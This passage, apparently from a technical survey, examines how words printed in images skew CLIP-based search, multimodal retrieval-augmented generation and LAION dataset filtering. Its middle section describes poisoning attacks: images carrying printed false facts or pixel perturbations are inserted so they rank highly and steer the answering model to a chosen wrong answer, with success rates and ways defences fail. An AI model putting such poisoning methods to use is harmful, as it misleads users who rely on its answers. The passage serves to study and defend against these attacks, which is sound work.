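Ordinary CLIP therefore reads text well enough to cause errors in photo search but too poorly to be much use for documents. One likely reason is that it shrinks a whole page to 224 pixels on a side. A headline may still be legible at that size, but the body text won't be. The two purpose-built models also beat the systems that first extract the text. Liu, Liang and colleagues attribute this to the layout and visual information lost when a page becomes plain text.

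Newer general-purpose models can search both by the text in an image and by what it depicts. On TextCaps, whose captions require reading the text in the picture, Shanbhogue and colleagues report a Recall@1 of 89.6% for Gemini Embedding 2, compared with 74.0% for Google's older model. On ordinary COCO captions, the scores are 62.9% and 53.1%. A model can therefore improve at both, but these results don't show whether a search for "cat" returns a picture of a cat or a picture of the word first when the collection contains both.

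### Why one fixed correction can't serve both kinds of search

Take an image x₁ of a word and an image x₂ of the thing it names. If x₁ has the higher textness, the two change places when s passes

s* = −(q · x₁ − q · x₂) / (b · x₁ − b · x₂)

For the word "cat" and the plain cat photograph in the earlier example, the threshold for s is −0.04 / 0.10, or −0.4. A user who wants the animal needs s below that, while a designer looking for lettering needs it above. Both type the same query, which produces the same query vector, so no single value of s can be right for both.

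The crossing point also varies between queries and between pairs of images. A value that works for "beach" may push down the best results for a brand name, which often show the brand. Making s positive for such searches isn't a good solution either, because it raises every image with a lot of text, whatever the text says. A search for a bakery called Rossi's would also promote parking notices.

### Separate indexes, routing and reranking

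One alternative is to index the words in images separately from the images' appearance. *Reading Text in the Wild with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) describes such a system, well before CLIP. A recogniser estimates which words each image contains, and the program builds an inverted index, which lists the images for each word. Once the index is built, searching millions of images takes less than a second.

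The appearance index is harder to build, because CLIP's image vectors still contain information about the words in the images. An operator can cover the text before encoding the images, use a learned projection that reduces the text's influence, or apply a negative s only when searching this index. Applying a negative s is the easiest to add to an existing engine, but it still lowers the rank of cat pictures with printed greetings.

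The engine then has to select which index to use. The simplest way is to let the user choose, with a switch between "shows" and "says" or a rule that quotation marks mean literal text. The engine can also infer the choice from the query. "Sign that says open" is clearly about words, and a product name probably is, but "apple" could be either. For ambiguous queries, the engine could show two rows of results.

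Tokura, Korekata and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, built automatic routing of this kind into a search system for household robots. A language model picks out names from the user's instruction, such as the brand on a bottle, and text recognition has already read the words in each stored image. The score is

cosine similarity + λρ

where ρ counts the word pieces shared by the names and the image's text, divided by the highest such count for any image in the collection. The system learns the weight λ during training. An image with no matching text gets no bonus, and it keeps its ordinary similarity score.

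On one set of instructions about images with text, the bonus raised Recall@10 (the share of searches with a correct image in the top ten) from 85.9% to 92.8%. When Tokura and colleagues matched the whole instruction against the text instead of only the names, they got 87.7%, so most of the gain depended on choosing the right words to match. On a set meant to test searches without scene text, the bonus raised Recall@10 only from 85.1% to 86.6%.

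This design avoids part of PicCollage's problem. "Cat" isn't a name, so a picture of the word should get no bonus, though its cosine similarity may still be too high. But a false label with the right brand name would get the full bonus. The extra steps also take time. A query took 2.0 seconds on average, including the call to the language model.

Mafla and colleagues describe simpler ways to combine a visual score v with a scene-text score t. Late fusion takes a weighted average, αv + (1 − α)t. A second method adds the text score only for the items that rank highest on text, so weak text matches don't affect the order. A third multiplies v by t and gives zero to everything outside the top text matches. In a search for "cat", the third would exclude nearly every photograph of a cat without writing on it, so it suits only queries known to be about text.

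Averages like these assume that the two scores are on comparable scales, and with CLIP they often aren't. CLIP gives two texts a higher similarity than a text and an image, even when the image is the better match. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) replaced a growing share of a collection's text documents with screenshots. Retrieval performance fell from 0.22 with text alone to 0.02 when 99% of the documents were screenshots, because the few remaining text documents ranked at the top whether or not they were relevant. Performance recovered when every document was a screenshot.

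Sun, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in the Text*, found the same bias in newer models. Adding irrelevant text passages to an image collection damaged the results far more than adding the same number of irrelevant images. On a merged collection of text, images and combined documents from six benchmarks, CLIP ViT-L/14 averaged 9.2 out of 100 on a measure of ranking quality. A calibration to reduce the difference between text and image scores raised this to 36.0. These experiments used text files, not words in pictures, but a search engine would have the same problem if it encoded words recognised in images with CLIP and ranked them in one list with the images. Keeping two lists, and either merging them by rank or showing them separately, avoids comparing the raw scores.

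The last remedy is to retrieve a shortlist with CLIP and reorder it with a slower model. In one example from *ELIP* (2025), the correct photograph of a muzzled racing greyhound was missing from CLIP's top five and came first after reranking. The paper's examples involve similar objects, such as bowls and frisbees, rather than printed words. A reranker for PicCollage's problem would have to tell a cat from the word "cat", which would also help any language model that answers questions from the search results. But a reranker can only reorder the images it receives, and in the collection with 40 "cat" designs, a shortlist of 40 would contain no photographs of cats.

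## Retrieval-augmented generation: images whose text misleads the answer

Some search systems pass their results to a language model, which uses them to answer the user's question. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and it is multimodal when the collection includes images. A misleading image can lead to a false answer, and the user may never see the image. On an ordinary results page, the user can see the image and notice that it is wrong.

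### From question to answer

The system first runs an ordinary vector search with the question as the query, then gives the question and the k most similar items to the answering model. *Re-ranking the Context for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a version that uses CLIP's two encoders and cosine similarity. The answering model may take the images directly as input, or another model may first turn them into written descriptions.

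Other systems search captions instead of image vectors. A model captions each image as it enters the collection, and the system compares the question with the captions. Words printed in an image can affect this search too, because the captioning model may copy them into the caption. The answering model may still receive only the image.

Many collections take in web pages or user-submitted files, so an outsider may be able to add items meant to mislead the system. Researchers call this poisoning the collection.

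### The retrieval and generation conditions

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, describe two conditions for a successful attack, which they adapt from earlier work on text collections. Write q for the question, P for the inserted item, M for the answering model and A for the wrong answer that the attacker wants:

retrieval: sim(q, P) > sim(q, D) for every genuine item D

generation: M(q, P) = A

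The retrieval condition is stricter than necessary when k is greater than 1, because the inserted item only has to score higher than the genuine item in k-th place. The generation condition may be too weak, because it tests the inserted item alone, while in practice the model may also receive up to k − 1 genuine items that contradict it.

An attack succeeds only if the system retrieves the inserted item and the item then changes the answer. If the item reaches the top k for 70% of questions and changes the answer in 70% of those cases, the attack works for only 49% of questions.

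### When one inserted image is enough

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the five best images in the collection score 0.30, 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. An attacker adds another photograph of the bridge, which would score 0.27 without text. Printing the bridge's name and a false opening year on the photograph raises its score to 0.29. These scores are invented, but the rise of 0.02 is about what Jenq and Shen measured when they printed a sneaker's title on its photograph.

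| k | Score to beat | Photograph without text (0.27) | Photograph with text (0.29) | Genuine images beside the one with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | Out | Out | – |
| 2 | 0.28 | Out | In | 1 |
| 3 | 0.26 | In | In | 2 |
| 5 | 0.22 | In | In | 4 |

At k = 2, the system retrieves the photograph only because of the lettering. At higher values of k, it would retrieve the photograph even without the lettering, but the false year still comes from the lettering. If the lettering raised the score to 0.31, the photograph would rank first, and a system with k = 1 would pass only that photograph to the answering model. The answer would then be wrong if the model accepted the printed year.

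With a larger k, the outcome also depends on what the genuine images show. If all four show only the bridge, the false year is the only date in the results. If one of them shows a plaque with the real date, the model receives two conflicting dates.

The size of the collection matters only because a larger collection can raise the score to beat. Adding 10,000 holiday photographs that score below 0.22 changes nothing in this example, but a larger collection is more likely to contain something that scores above 0.29.

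### How printed words can meet both conditions

Text printed in an image can help the image get retrieved, because CLIP search tends to favour images that contain the query's words. It can also help mislead the answer, because models that accept images tend to treat text in them as evidence, as *QuISE* (2026) notes. A single line of text can therefore bring an image into the results and supply the wrong answer.

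*Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) tested whether the meaning of added words matters or whether any lettering would disturb the model. The models had to judge whether pictures were real or AI-generated. For each model, the researchers took 100 pictures it had misjudged and added text supporting the right answer. The most effective text corrected 74% of the errors for one model and 61% for another, while random text corrected only 38% and 15%, so much of the effect came from the words' meaning.

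*One Pic is All it Takes* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing both conditions. Its system stored 1,000 document pages as images and normally gave only the top result to a small answering model. The researchers used two commercial models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to generate page images meant to rank highly for one question and support a chosen wrong answer. The table shows the results with CLIP as the retriever.

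| Model that made the page | Page ranked first | Similarity of the answer to the chosen wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 0.41 to 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 40% | 0.64 to 0.87 |

The researchers measured the similarity with the inserted page as the only evidence, and it is 1 when the answering model gives the wrong answer word for word. A score of about 0.5 is weak evidence that an attack worked, since attacks that failed to transfer to the tested models still averaged 0.46, probably because the wrong answer was about the same subject as the right one. Gemini's pages met the retrieval condition every time, but by this measure they rarely changed the answer much. GPT-5's pages changed the answer more but reached first place less often.

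Shereen and colleagues attribute the partial success of these pages to their text, which both the retriever and the answering model could read. That seems likely, but they didn't test the same pages with the text removed. The results come from only five runs per set-up, so 40% means two runs. CLIP is a weak retriever for documents, but better retrievers were also vulnerable. Gemini's pages ranked first in every run with one better retriever and in 60% of runs with another.

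One page could sometimes carry false answers to two unrelated questions. These pages ranked first 48% of the time, and the generated answers had an average similarity of 0.71 to the intended false answers. A page designed to block answers to five related questions failed almost completely, ranking first only 1% of the time.

Printed text has much less influence when the model also has accurate written sources. In *Trust Before Fusion*, Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov (2026) gave answering models five text passages and one image for each of 110 factual questions. They altered the images in seven ways, including printing a false claim on them. When the passages were accurate, the altered images changed the average score by at most 2.6 points out of 100. False passages with an unaltered image lowered it by as much as 42.4 points.

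The 2.6-point figure is an average over all seven kinds of alteration, so the effect of printed claims alone may have been larger or smaller. The model also received the evidence directly, with no retrieval step. Text could answer the questions in the experiment, which suggests that printed words are a greater risk when the image is the main source.

### Three attacks that don't add printed words

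Poisoned-MRAG (March 2025), Vis-Poison (August 2026) and FAIRP (November 2026) mislead multimodal systems without adding legible words to an image, so their success rates don't measure how well a printed caption would work.

| | Poisoned-MRAG | Vis-Poison | FAIRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls | Image and paired text | Image only | Image only |
| Source of the error | False paired text | False picture | Irrelevant images that displace useful evidence |
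| Pixel perturbations | In one of two versions | No | Yes |
| Added printed words | No | No, but existing signs may change | No |
| Items inserted per question | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Collection size | 481,782 or 335,135 | 1,000 to 30,000 | 481,782 |
| Results given to the model (k) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Success rate | 86% to 98% | 40% to 65% | 78% on average |

In Poisoned-MRAG, each question comes with an image, and each stored item pairs an image with a text. Liu, Yuan and colleagues put the false answer in the paired text because they considered existing ways of steering a closed model through images too resource-intensive or too weak. The simpler version of the attack inserts a copy of the user's image. The other inserts an image that matches the false text, with small pixel changes that move its vector towards the question's.

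The retriever was a version of CLIP fine-tuned for combined image and text search. Across eight answering models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the copied image produced the chosen wrong answer for 98% of questions on one collection and 94% on the other. The matching image did so for 90% and 86%. Without an attack, the models answered 94% and 81% of the questions correctly. In a comparison using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best competing attack succeeded for 18% and 32% of questions.

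These high success rates depend partly on the number of inserted items, because five can fill all three places in the results. When Liu, Yuan and colleagues removed duplicate images, only one of the five copies remained. It still took one of the three places for every question, but success fell from 98% to 54% on the first collection and from 96% to 78% on the second.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, used realistic photo edits instead of false text. They altered a relevant photograph to show a wrong answer, for example by changing an object's colour. The attacker didn't need access to the retriever or the answering model. Each test added one edited photograph to a collection from COCO or Flickr30k, and the system used only the top result.

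CLIP ViT-B/16, used as the retriever, ranked the edited photograph first for 88.7% of questions in a collection of 1,000 COCO images and for 66.8% in a collection of 30,000. When six answering models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, received the photograph, they gave the chosen wrong answer 69.8% of the time. Multiplying 66.8% by 69.8% gives a predicted overall success rate of about 47%. The lowest success rates in the direct image searches, presumably those with CLIP, were between 45.6% and 49.0%.

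For comparison, the models answered 49.3% of the questions correctly with no image and 83.6% with the original photograph. Even when a model could answer correctly on its own, the edited photograph led it to the chosen wrong answer 62.4% of the time.

Two features of the test probably made the attack look stronger than it would be in practice. The success rates cover only the 73% of attempted edits that passed a check that the picture supported the wrong answer. Also, COCO and Flickr30k consist mostly of everyday scenes, while many questions were about particular birds or buildings, so the edited photograph may have competed with few similar images for retrieval.

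In Vis-Poison, Liang and colleagues allowed changes to lettering that was already part of the scene, but not new captions or floating words. Their edits to signs produced the wrong answer 78.6% of the time, compared with 86.9% for changes of colour and 58.0% for changes in the number of objects. A convincing false sign can therefore meet the generation condition, though these figures don't show whether its words helped the image rank.

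In *FAIRP*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the pixels of images unrelated to the question until the retriever ranked them highly, which required full access to its image encoder. The system wrote the captions for these images itself. The researchers didn't choose a wrong answer for it to give, and the inserted items contained no false claims. They did harm by taking the places of useful items.

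The attack's average success rate was 77.6% across three retrievers and four answering models. It ranged from 68% with SigLIP to 89% with the fine-tuned CLIP model that Poisoned-MRAG also used. These rates count only questions that the system got right with retrieval and wrong without it. Over all 1,000 questions, retrieval from a clean collection raised average accuracy from 17.4% to 30.4%, and the attack removed that gain, lowering accuracy to about 17.2%.

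Ju and colleagues also show why an attack can fail even when an inserted image reaches the top k. In image-only searches with SigLIP, at least one inserted image always reached the top three, whether they added one image or three. But the attack succeeded 22.8% of the time with one image and 95.2% with three, because a single inserted image left two places for useful evidence. With retrievers other than the one they were made for, the images reached the top three only 3% of the time.

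Of the 1,000 questions, 801 asked about facts that a picture doesn't normally show, such as the year a building was built. Ju and colleagues point out that attacks based on realistic edits can't easily falsify such facts. One reason to study in-image text separately is that it can falsify them, as in the bridge example.

### Screening images before retrieval

According to *DSPrompt* (2026), most retrieval-side defences in multimodal systems check whether an image agrees with its paired text. Such a check should catch a photograph of the White House paired with a text about Buckingham Palace, but it is much less useful when the attacker makes the image and text agree. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested its attack against a filter that discards pairs with low cosine similarity, and against filters for unusual clusters of images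 or texts. The attack remained effective against all of them.

FAIRP can pass an agreement check because the system's captions often still describe the altered images correctly. Printed text may pass even more easily, since a caption that repeats the printed words would tend to have a higher CLIP score with the image.

An operator could also screen the words in each image. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) notes that the filters operators use against malicious instructions examine text inputs but not the pixels of accompanying images, so the operator could run text recognition first and pass the recognised words to such a filter. This would probably catch some printed instructions, but the operator would have to check the fact itself to catch a false opening year, because it looks just like a true one.

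Liang and colleagues tested a similar defence using captions. GPT-5.4 described 180 edited photographs, and other models checked the descriptions for malicious instructions and false facts. This blocked only 22.8% of the photographs, largely because the captions tended to leave out the altered detail. A tool that detects edited images blocked 3.9%. The caption checks worked better on earlier attacks that used text for their false claims or instructions, and blocked one of these attacks every time. Text recognition might work better than captions against printed words, because it is designed to transcribe all of them.

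Operators can also try to clean the images. Liu, Yuan and colleagues tested a method that removes faint pixel changes, and it lowered the success of their perturbed images by 66 percentage points. But it lowered accuracy without an attack from 82% to 70%, and processing one collection took about 23 hours on four A100 processors. Since the method is meant to preserve what a picture shows, it would probably leave legible words in place.

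### Checking evidence before answering

Rewording the question reduced Poisoned-MRAG's success rate on one collection from 94% to 74% for the matching images, but only from 98% to 95% for the copied ones. In FAIRP, 84.4% of the successful attacks still worked after rewording.

Retrieving more items can help by giving the model evidence that contradicts the inserted item. In Vis-Poison, retrieving three items instead of one reduced the rate of wrong answers from 70.6% to 63.1% in cases where the edited photograph ranked first. In Shereen and colleagues' tests with CLIP, retrieving five items instead of one completely defeated a pixel attack designed for one. The benefit shrank when they redesigned the attack for five items, with answers averaging a similarity of 0.57 to the attacker's text, compared with 1.00 in the original attack.

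Eletter and colleagues tested a defence that decides how far to trust each source. The system writes three answers: one from the model's own knowledge, one from the retrieved text, and one from the text and image together. Another model call then judges the evidence, and a fixed rule selects an answer. With GPT-4o mini, the defence raised the average score from 0.490 to 0.751 when the text passages were false, but lowered it slightly, from 0.908 to 0.881, when they were accurate.

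This defence needs three extra model calls per question and a model that can judge evidence well. With Llama 3.2 11B Vision, it lowered the score on false passages from 0.376 to 0.255. Its results are also weak evidence about protection from words printed in images, because the judging step received the image's title and caption but not its pixels, and a simpler version that judged only the text passages did almost as well overall.

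Reranking could push inserted items out of the results before they reach the model. *DSPrompt* does this by changing the embeddings, without retraining the retriever. Similarly, another model could judge whether the retrieved images are relevant and support the answer. Shereen and colleagues found that two of three small models reliably gave their pixel attacks low ratings. But when they designed an attack to fool a particular judge as well, that judge's average ratings rose to between 0.79 and 1.00 out of 1.

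Checks like these are less suited to catching false text, because a relevant image can still be wrong. A photograph of the right bridge that includes text giving a false opening year is highly relevant to the question but supports the wrong answer. A reranker that scores only relevance might even rank it higher.

With majority voting, the model answers from each retrieved item separately and the system keeps the most common answer. Shereen and colleagues expect this to detect a single inserted image easily, though it would slow the system and might reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. For the bridge, it would work only if several of the other items gave the real opening year. If the other four were photographs without a date, the false date would be the only one retrieved.

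## Why captions printed in images pass CLIP-score filters

Dataset builders use CLIP to choose the web images that later models will train on. They keep an image and its caption if the pair's CLIP score is above a threshold, and a caption printed in the image raises that score. This usually happens without any intent to mislead. For example, a book's title is a correct caption for its cover, but the score may come from the lettering rather than from anything pictured.

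### From web pages to LAION-5B

LAION is a German non-profit that publishes very large collections of image-text pairs. OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes LAION's datasets as the most common substitute.

Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) describe the first large release in *LAION-400M*. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt text, which they used as captions. They dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data, and removed duplicates. They then encoded each image and caption with CLIP and discarded every pair that scored below 0.3.

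*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), the much larger second release, followed the same plan but also sorted captions by language. It scored English pairs with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and the rest with a multilingual version of that model. OpenAI had not yet released its larger CLIP models when the work began. The filter removed about 90% of roughly 50 billion candidates.

| Dataset | Threshold | Pairs kept |
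|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 0.30 | 413 million |
| LAION-5B, English (LAION-2B) | 0.28 | 2.32 billion |
| LAION-5B, other languages | 0.26 | 2.26 billion |
| LAION-5B, language unclear | 0.26 | 1.27 billion |

Some later accounts differ from these figures. Maini and colleagues, for example, give LAION-400M's threshold as 0.281. They may have confused it with a DataComp threshold. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) reports that 0.281 is the ViT-B/32 score that separates the top 30% of DataComp's pool from the rest.

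Accounts also differ on how LAION chose its thresholds. Buschek and Thorp, in *Models All The Way Down*, write that LAION trained a model on sample data and compared it against standard benchmarks. But in LAION's dataset announcement, also titled *LAION-5B*, Beaumont (2022) writes that people chose them by inspecting test results. Inspection would catch captions that don't fit their images, but it probably wouldn't catch a book cover captioned with its title, because that caption looks correct.

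Small differences in score decide which pairs a filter keeps. Buschek and Thorp found that 937 million pairs, 16% of LAION-5B, score within 0.01 of the threshold. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) shows how arbitrary the result can be. For an official portrait of Barack Obama, a factual description scored below 0.3 and a conspiracy theory scored above it, so a filter set at 0.3 would keep only the conspiracy theory.

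Dataset builders still filter by CLIP score because it works fairly well. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) calls the score a very strong baseline for filtering, and the paper's own measure of how informative a caption is didn't beat it.

### How often captions repeat printed words

Lin and colleagues ran text recognition on 1.99 billion LAION-2B images. The dataset lists more pairs than that, but it stores links instead of images, and some links had probably stopped working. The program compared the set of words in each caption with the set of words it found in the image:

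match rate = (caption words also found in the image) / (all caption words)

One caption in the dataset is "Nobody Knows But You by Anica Mrose Rissi". The program found every word except "by" in the image, so the match rate is 88%. For "Best Sheep Trainer Alive Frosted Glass Mug", it found the first four of seven words, a match rate of 57%. The mug's caption also names the object, so a model could learn something about mugs from it.

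| LAION-2B | Count or rate |
|---|---|
| Images examined | 1,985,284,122 |
| Images with text | 1,083,896,427 (54.6%) |
| Images sharing at least one exact word with the caption | 663,600,432 (33.4%) |
| Average match rate, exact words | 15.42% |
| Average match rate, approximate words | 30.46% |

The averages include images without text, which have a match rate of zero. Among the third of pairs with at least one exact match, the average rate works out at 46%, meaning that printed words make up nearly half of the caption on average.

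The figures in the paper's table are more reliable than those in its text. According to the introduction, over 90% of captions have a matching word, but the counts give 33.4% of all pairs and 61.2% of pairs whose images contain text. The abstract's figure of around 30% of caption words appearing in the images is true only for approximate matches.

Approximate matching allows for small spelling differences, which helps when the software misreads a letter, but it can also match different words that look alike. Exact matching misses any word the software misreads. It also counts common words such as "the", so some of the 663.6 million pairs may share nothing important. Lin and colleagues also found that their software handled images with more than 100 separate words poorly, though these made up only about 2% of the dataset.

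Printed captions are especially common in the images with the highest CLIP scores. Lin and colleagues found that text-heavy images dominate the top 5% of LAION-2B. The top-scoring images in the most text-heavy groups include posters, book covers, advertisements, television screenshots and presentation slides. Buschek and Thorp looked at even higher-scoring pairs, those above 0.46, and found mostly images whose text matched the alt text. Lin and colleagues also found that larger text didn't usually produce a higher score, and that even small text could dominate the score.

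### What happens to the score without the text

High scores alone don't prove that the text is responsible, because a poster may also have a clear picture and a careful caption. Lin and colleagues got better evidence by painting over the text and scoring the images with ViT-B/32, the model that had filtered the English pairs. Their full results include a version in which they painted over only the words that the caption repeats.

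| Version of the image | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Original, with text | 0.3358 |
| All text filled in | 0.2974 |
| Random regions filled in, shaped like all the text | 0.3260 |
| Only words shared with the caption filled in | 0.2993 |
| Random regions filled in, shaped like the shared words | 0.3341 |

Filling in all the text lowered the mean by 0.0384, but filling in random regions also lowered it, by 0.0098, simply by damaging the picture. The right comparison is therefore between the two damaged versions:

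0.3260 − 0.2974 = 0.0286

By this estimate, the text contributes about 0.029, or three-quarters of the total fall. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because a random region may cover some of the image's text and may be more likely than a caption area to cover the main object. Either would lower the control score and make the estimate too low.

Most of the effect comes from words that the caption repeats. Filling in only those words lowered the mean score almost as much as filling in all the text, although it damaged much less of the picture. The control for this test lowered the mean by only 0.0017. This is consistent with CLIP matching words in the image to words in the caption. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) similarly warns that text overlapping with a caption can produce a very high score even when the text doesn't reflect what the image means.

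A contribution of 0.029 is large for a filter with so many pairs close to its threshold of 0.28. But the mean score with all text filled in is still 0.2974. Adding back the 0.0098 lost to damage gives about 0.307 for an undamaged picture without the words, so many pairs with text would have passed anyway.

The mean score of 0.2974 doesn't show exactly how many pairs would pass. If the scores were spread evenly around it, more than half would pass even with the damage. The pairs that depend on their text are probably those whose images have little else that matches the caption. Maini and colleagues found that text was the only link to the caption in about a fifth of the 500 pairs they sorted by hand. The threshold also matters, since the same mean would fall just short of LAION-400M's 0.30.

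### Printed captions before any filter

The text-removal test shows that printed words raise scores among pairs that passed the filter, but not how common images with printed captions were before filtering. LAION-2B could contain many of them because the filter favours them, because they are common on the web, or both.

The web has many images whose alt text repeats the words printed in them. Buschek and Thorp traced 72 million LAION-5B pairs to SlidePlayer, a site for sharing presentations, which seems to fill in alt text automatically with the words on each slide. Another 140 million came from the shopping platform Shopify, where sellers often write alt text to rank well in search engines. If a seller's alt text gives the brand and product name, it may well repeat the words on the package.

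OpenAI's original CLIP is further evidence, because it learned to read text in images from training data that can't have passed through a CLIP filter. CLIP didn't exist yet when OpenAI collected the data. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, OpenAI chose image-text pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 search queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query.

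Models trained on unfiltered DataComp data also learn to read. Lin and colleagues rendered single words on blank backgrounds and measured the similarity each model gave between the picture and the typed word. A model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered pairs averaged 0.338, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.163 for a model trained on LAION images with no detected text. Scores from different models aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that unfiltered web data contains many printed captions.

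### CC12M and MMC4 as comparisons

Lin and colleagues also profiled CC12M, a set of web images and captions selected by rules without CLIP, to test whether CLIP filtering makes printed captions more common than they already are on the web. They profiled MMC4, which places images within longer passages of text, for the same reason.

| | LAION-2B | CC12M | MMC4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 1.99 billion | 9.2 million | 527 million |
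| Images with text | 54.60% | 37.06% | 50.20% |
| Exact match rate, all pairs | 15.42% | 6.21% | 2.88% |
| Exact match rate, images with text | 28.24% | 16.75% | 5.75% |
| Approximate match rate, all pairs | 30.46% | 15.94% | 15.70% |

The last two rows for CC12M and MMC4 swap the paper's values, which appear to be mislabelled. The rate for all pairs should equal the rate for images with text multiplied by the share of images with text. For CC12M, 16.75% of 37.06% gives the expected 6.21%, while the paper's 15.94% would give 5.91%. The same correction works for MMC4.

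The share of images that contain text is about 1.5 times as large in LAION-2B as in CC12M. Among those images, the share of caption words that also appear in the image is about 1.7 times as large. Together these account for the 2.5-fold difference in the overall match rate. This is consistent with a filter that favours text that matches the caption, not just any text.

The shares also give a rough idea of how strong the filter's preference would have to be. Let p be the share of images with text before filtering and p′ the share afterwards. If images with text pass r times as often as the others, then

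r = [p′ / (1 − p′)] / [p / (1 − p)]

If LAION-2B's 54.60% is the share after filtering, r is about 2.0 with CC12M's 37.06% as the starting share, but only 1.2 with MMC4's 50.20%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on which dataset better represents the web before filtering, and neither represents it well.

CC12M wasn't filtered with CLIP, but its own cleaning rules may have removed many advertisements, titles or product names. It also differs greatly from a sample of raw web pairs. Its mean CLIP score is 0.302, above LAION's English threshold, whereas about nine in ten of LAION's candidates failed. CC12M's lower text rates could therefore reflect its own rules as much as the absence of a CLIP filter.

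MMC4 is a worse control because its builders did use CLIP, to choose which passage to put beside each image. Its text is also much longer than LAION's captions, as Lin and colleagues point out, and this automatically lowers the match rate. Three printed words make up 30% of a ten-word caption but only 7.5% of a forty-word passage. MMC4's low match rate of 2.88% is therefore weak evidence that it avoided the problem, especially as half of its images contain text.

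Printed captions also raise CLIP scores in CC12M, a dataset that was not filtered with CLIP. When Lin and colleagues removed the text from its images by filling in those regions, the mean CLIP score for the whole dataset fell from 0.3021 to 0.2912. Only 37.06% of the images had text to remove, so the fall per affected image was about 0.029, compared with 0.038 in LAION-2B. There was no random-region control for CC12M, but if the damage from filling in regions lowered the score by about 0.01, as it did in LAION-2B, the text itself had added roughly 0.02.

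The higher scores of pairs with text in the image can have a large effect when a filter is strict. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold lets through 10% of pairs without text. If pairs with text are otherwise similar but score 0.02 higher, about 19% of them pass. The standard deviation is invented, and pairs with text may differ in other ways, but the example shows that a small rise in score can nearly double the pass rate. The effect would be smaller with a looser filter. If half of the pairs without text passed, the same rise would increase the pass rate only to 66%.

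### The missing measurement

The direct test would compare CLIP-filter pass rates for images with and without text in a pool not already filtered by CLIP. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) describe such a pool, CommonPool, in *DataComp*. It contains 12.8 billion image and alt-text pairs from Common Crawl, with a CLIP score for each pair. They removed unsafe content and images close to those in their test sets, and they blurred faces, but they left the choice of CLIP threshold to the competition's entrants.

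No study appears to have published the share of CommonPool images that contain text, or their pass rate. The evidence that CLIP-score filters favour these images is only partial. For example, *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024) notes that the images removed by text-based filters tend to have high CLIP scores.

Hong and colleagues applied a CLIP filter that kept the top 30% of 12.8 million CommonPool pairs, then compared the pass rates of different groups. They grouped pairs by language, website and the apparent characteristics of people in the images, but not by in-image text. Someone could repeat the analysis for in-image text by running text recognition on the same images and separating text that matches the caption from text that doesn't.

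The result would still apply only loosely to LAION. A ViT-B/32 threshold of 0.281 keeps 30% of CommonPool, while similar thresholds kept only about a tenth of LAION's candidates, so the two pools must have differed before filtering. Language could also distort the comparison. Hong and colleagues found that 48% of pairs with English captions passed, compared with 30% overall. If images with text have English captions more often than other images, they would pass more often even if CLIP couldn't recognize the text. A fair test would therefore compare pairs within one language.

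## Masking or removing text before the filter

Dataset builders can try to correct for captions printed inside images without knowing exactly how much a CLIP-score filter favours them. They can drop images that contain text, blur the text, or hide it only while CLIP computes the score. The hardest image-caption pairs to handle are those where the printed text and the picture both match the caption, because the text inflates the score but the picture is still useful for training. The table shows what each method would do if its text-detection software made no mistakes.

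| Image and caption | Drop if text matches caption | Drop if any text | Blur text | Hide text during scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book cover, captioned with its title | Dropped | Dropped | Kept, title blurred | Usually dropped |
| Wine bottle labelled "vintage", captioned "vintage wine" | Dropped | Dropped | Kept, label blurred | Kept if the bottle scores high enough |
| Beach with a website's name in the corner, captioned "sandy beach" | Kept | Dropped | Kept, name blurred | Kept if the beach scores high enough |

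### Dropping captions that repeat printed words

Radenovic, Dubey and colleagues (2023), in *Filtering, Distillation, and Hard Negatives for Vision-Language Pre-Training*, ran text recognition on images from LAION-2B. They dropped an image-caption pair if the software was at least 80% confident in what it read and at least five characters in a row matched the caption. This rule can't catch captions shorter than five characters, such as "cat", and most of the failures they noticed involved text in languages other than English.

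They applied text matching after filtering the captions with two rules. Each caption had to describe at least one attribute or relation of an object, and it had to mention an action. The action rule was mainly meant to remove product listings. The table compares ViT-B/32 models trained on 4 billion examples from each set, counting repeats. The COCO column gives Recall@1 for finding an image from its caption.

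| Pairs kept | Size | ImageNet | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.98 billion | 60.8% | 33.7% |
| CLIP score of at least 0.35 | 440 million | 52.5% | 29.8% |
| Caption rules | 642 million | 58.7% | 35.9% |
| Caption rules and text matching | 438 million | 61.5% | 37.6% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of text matching. It removed about a third of the remaining pairs, and the model still improved by 2.8 points on ImageNet and 1.7 on COCO.

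The strict CLIP-score filter kept almost the same number of pairs as the full set of rules, but the model trained on those pairs scored 9 points lower on ImageNet. Radenovic and colleagues conclude that the filter discarded too many useful pairs. It probably also kept too many poor ones, since text-heavy images dominate the pairs with the highest CLIP scores in LAION-2B.

### Blurring text, or dropping every image that has any

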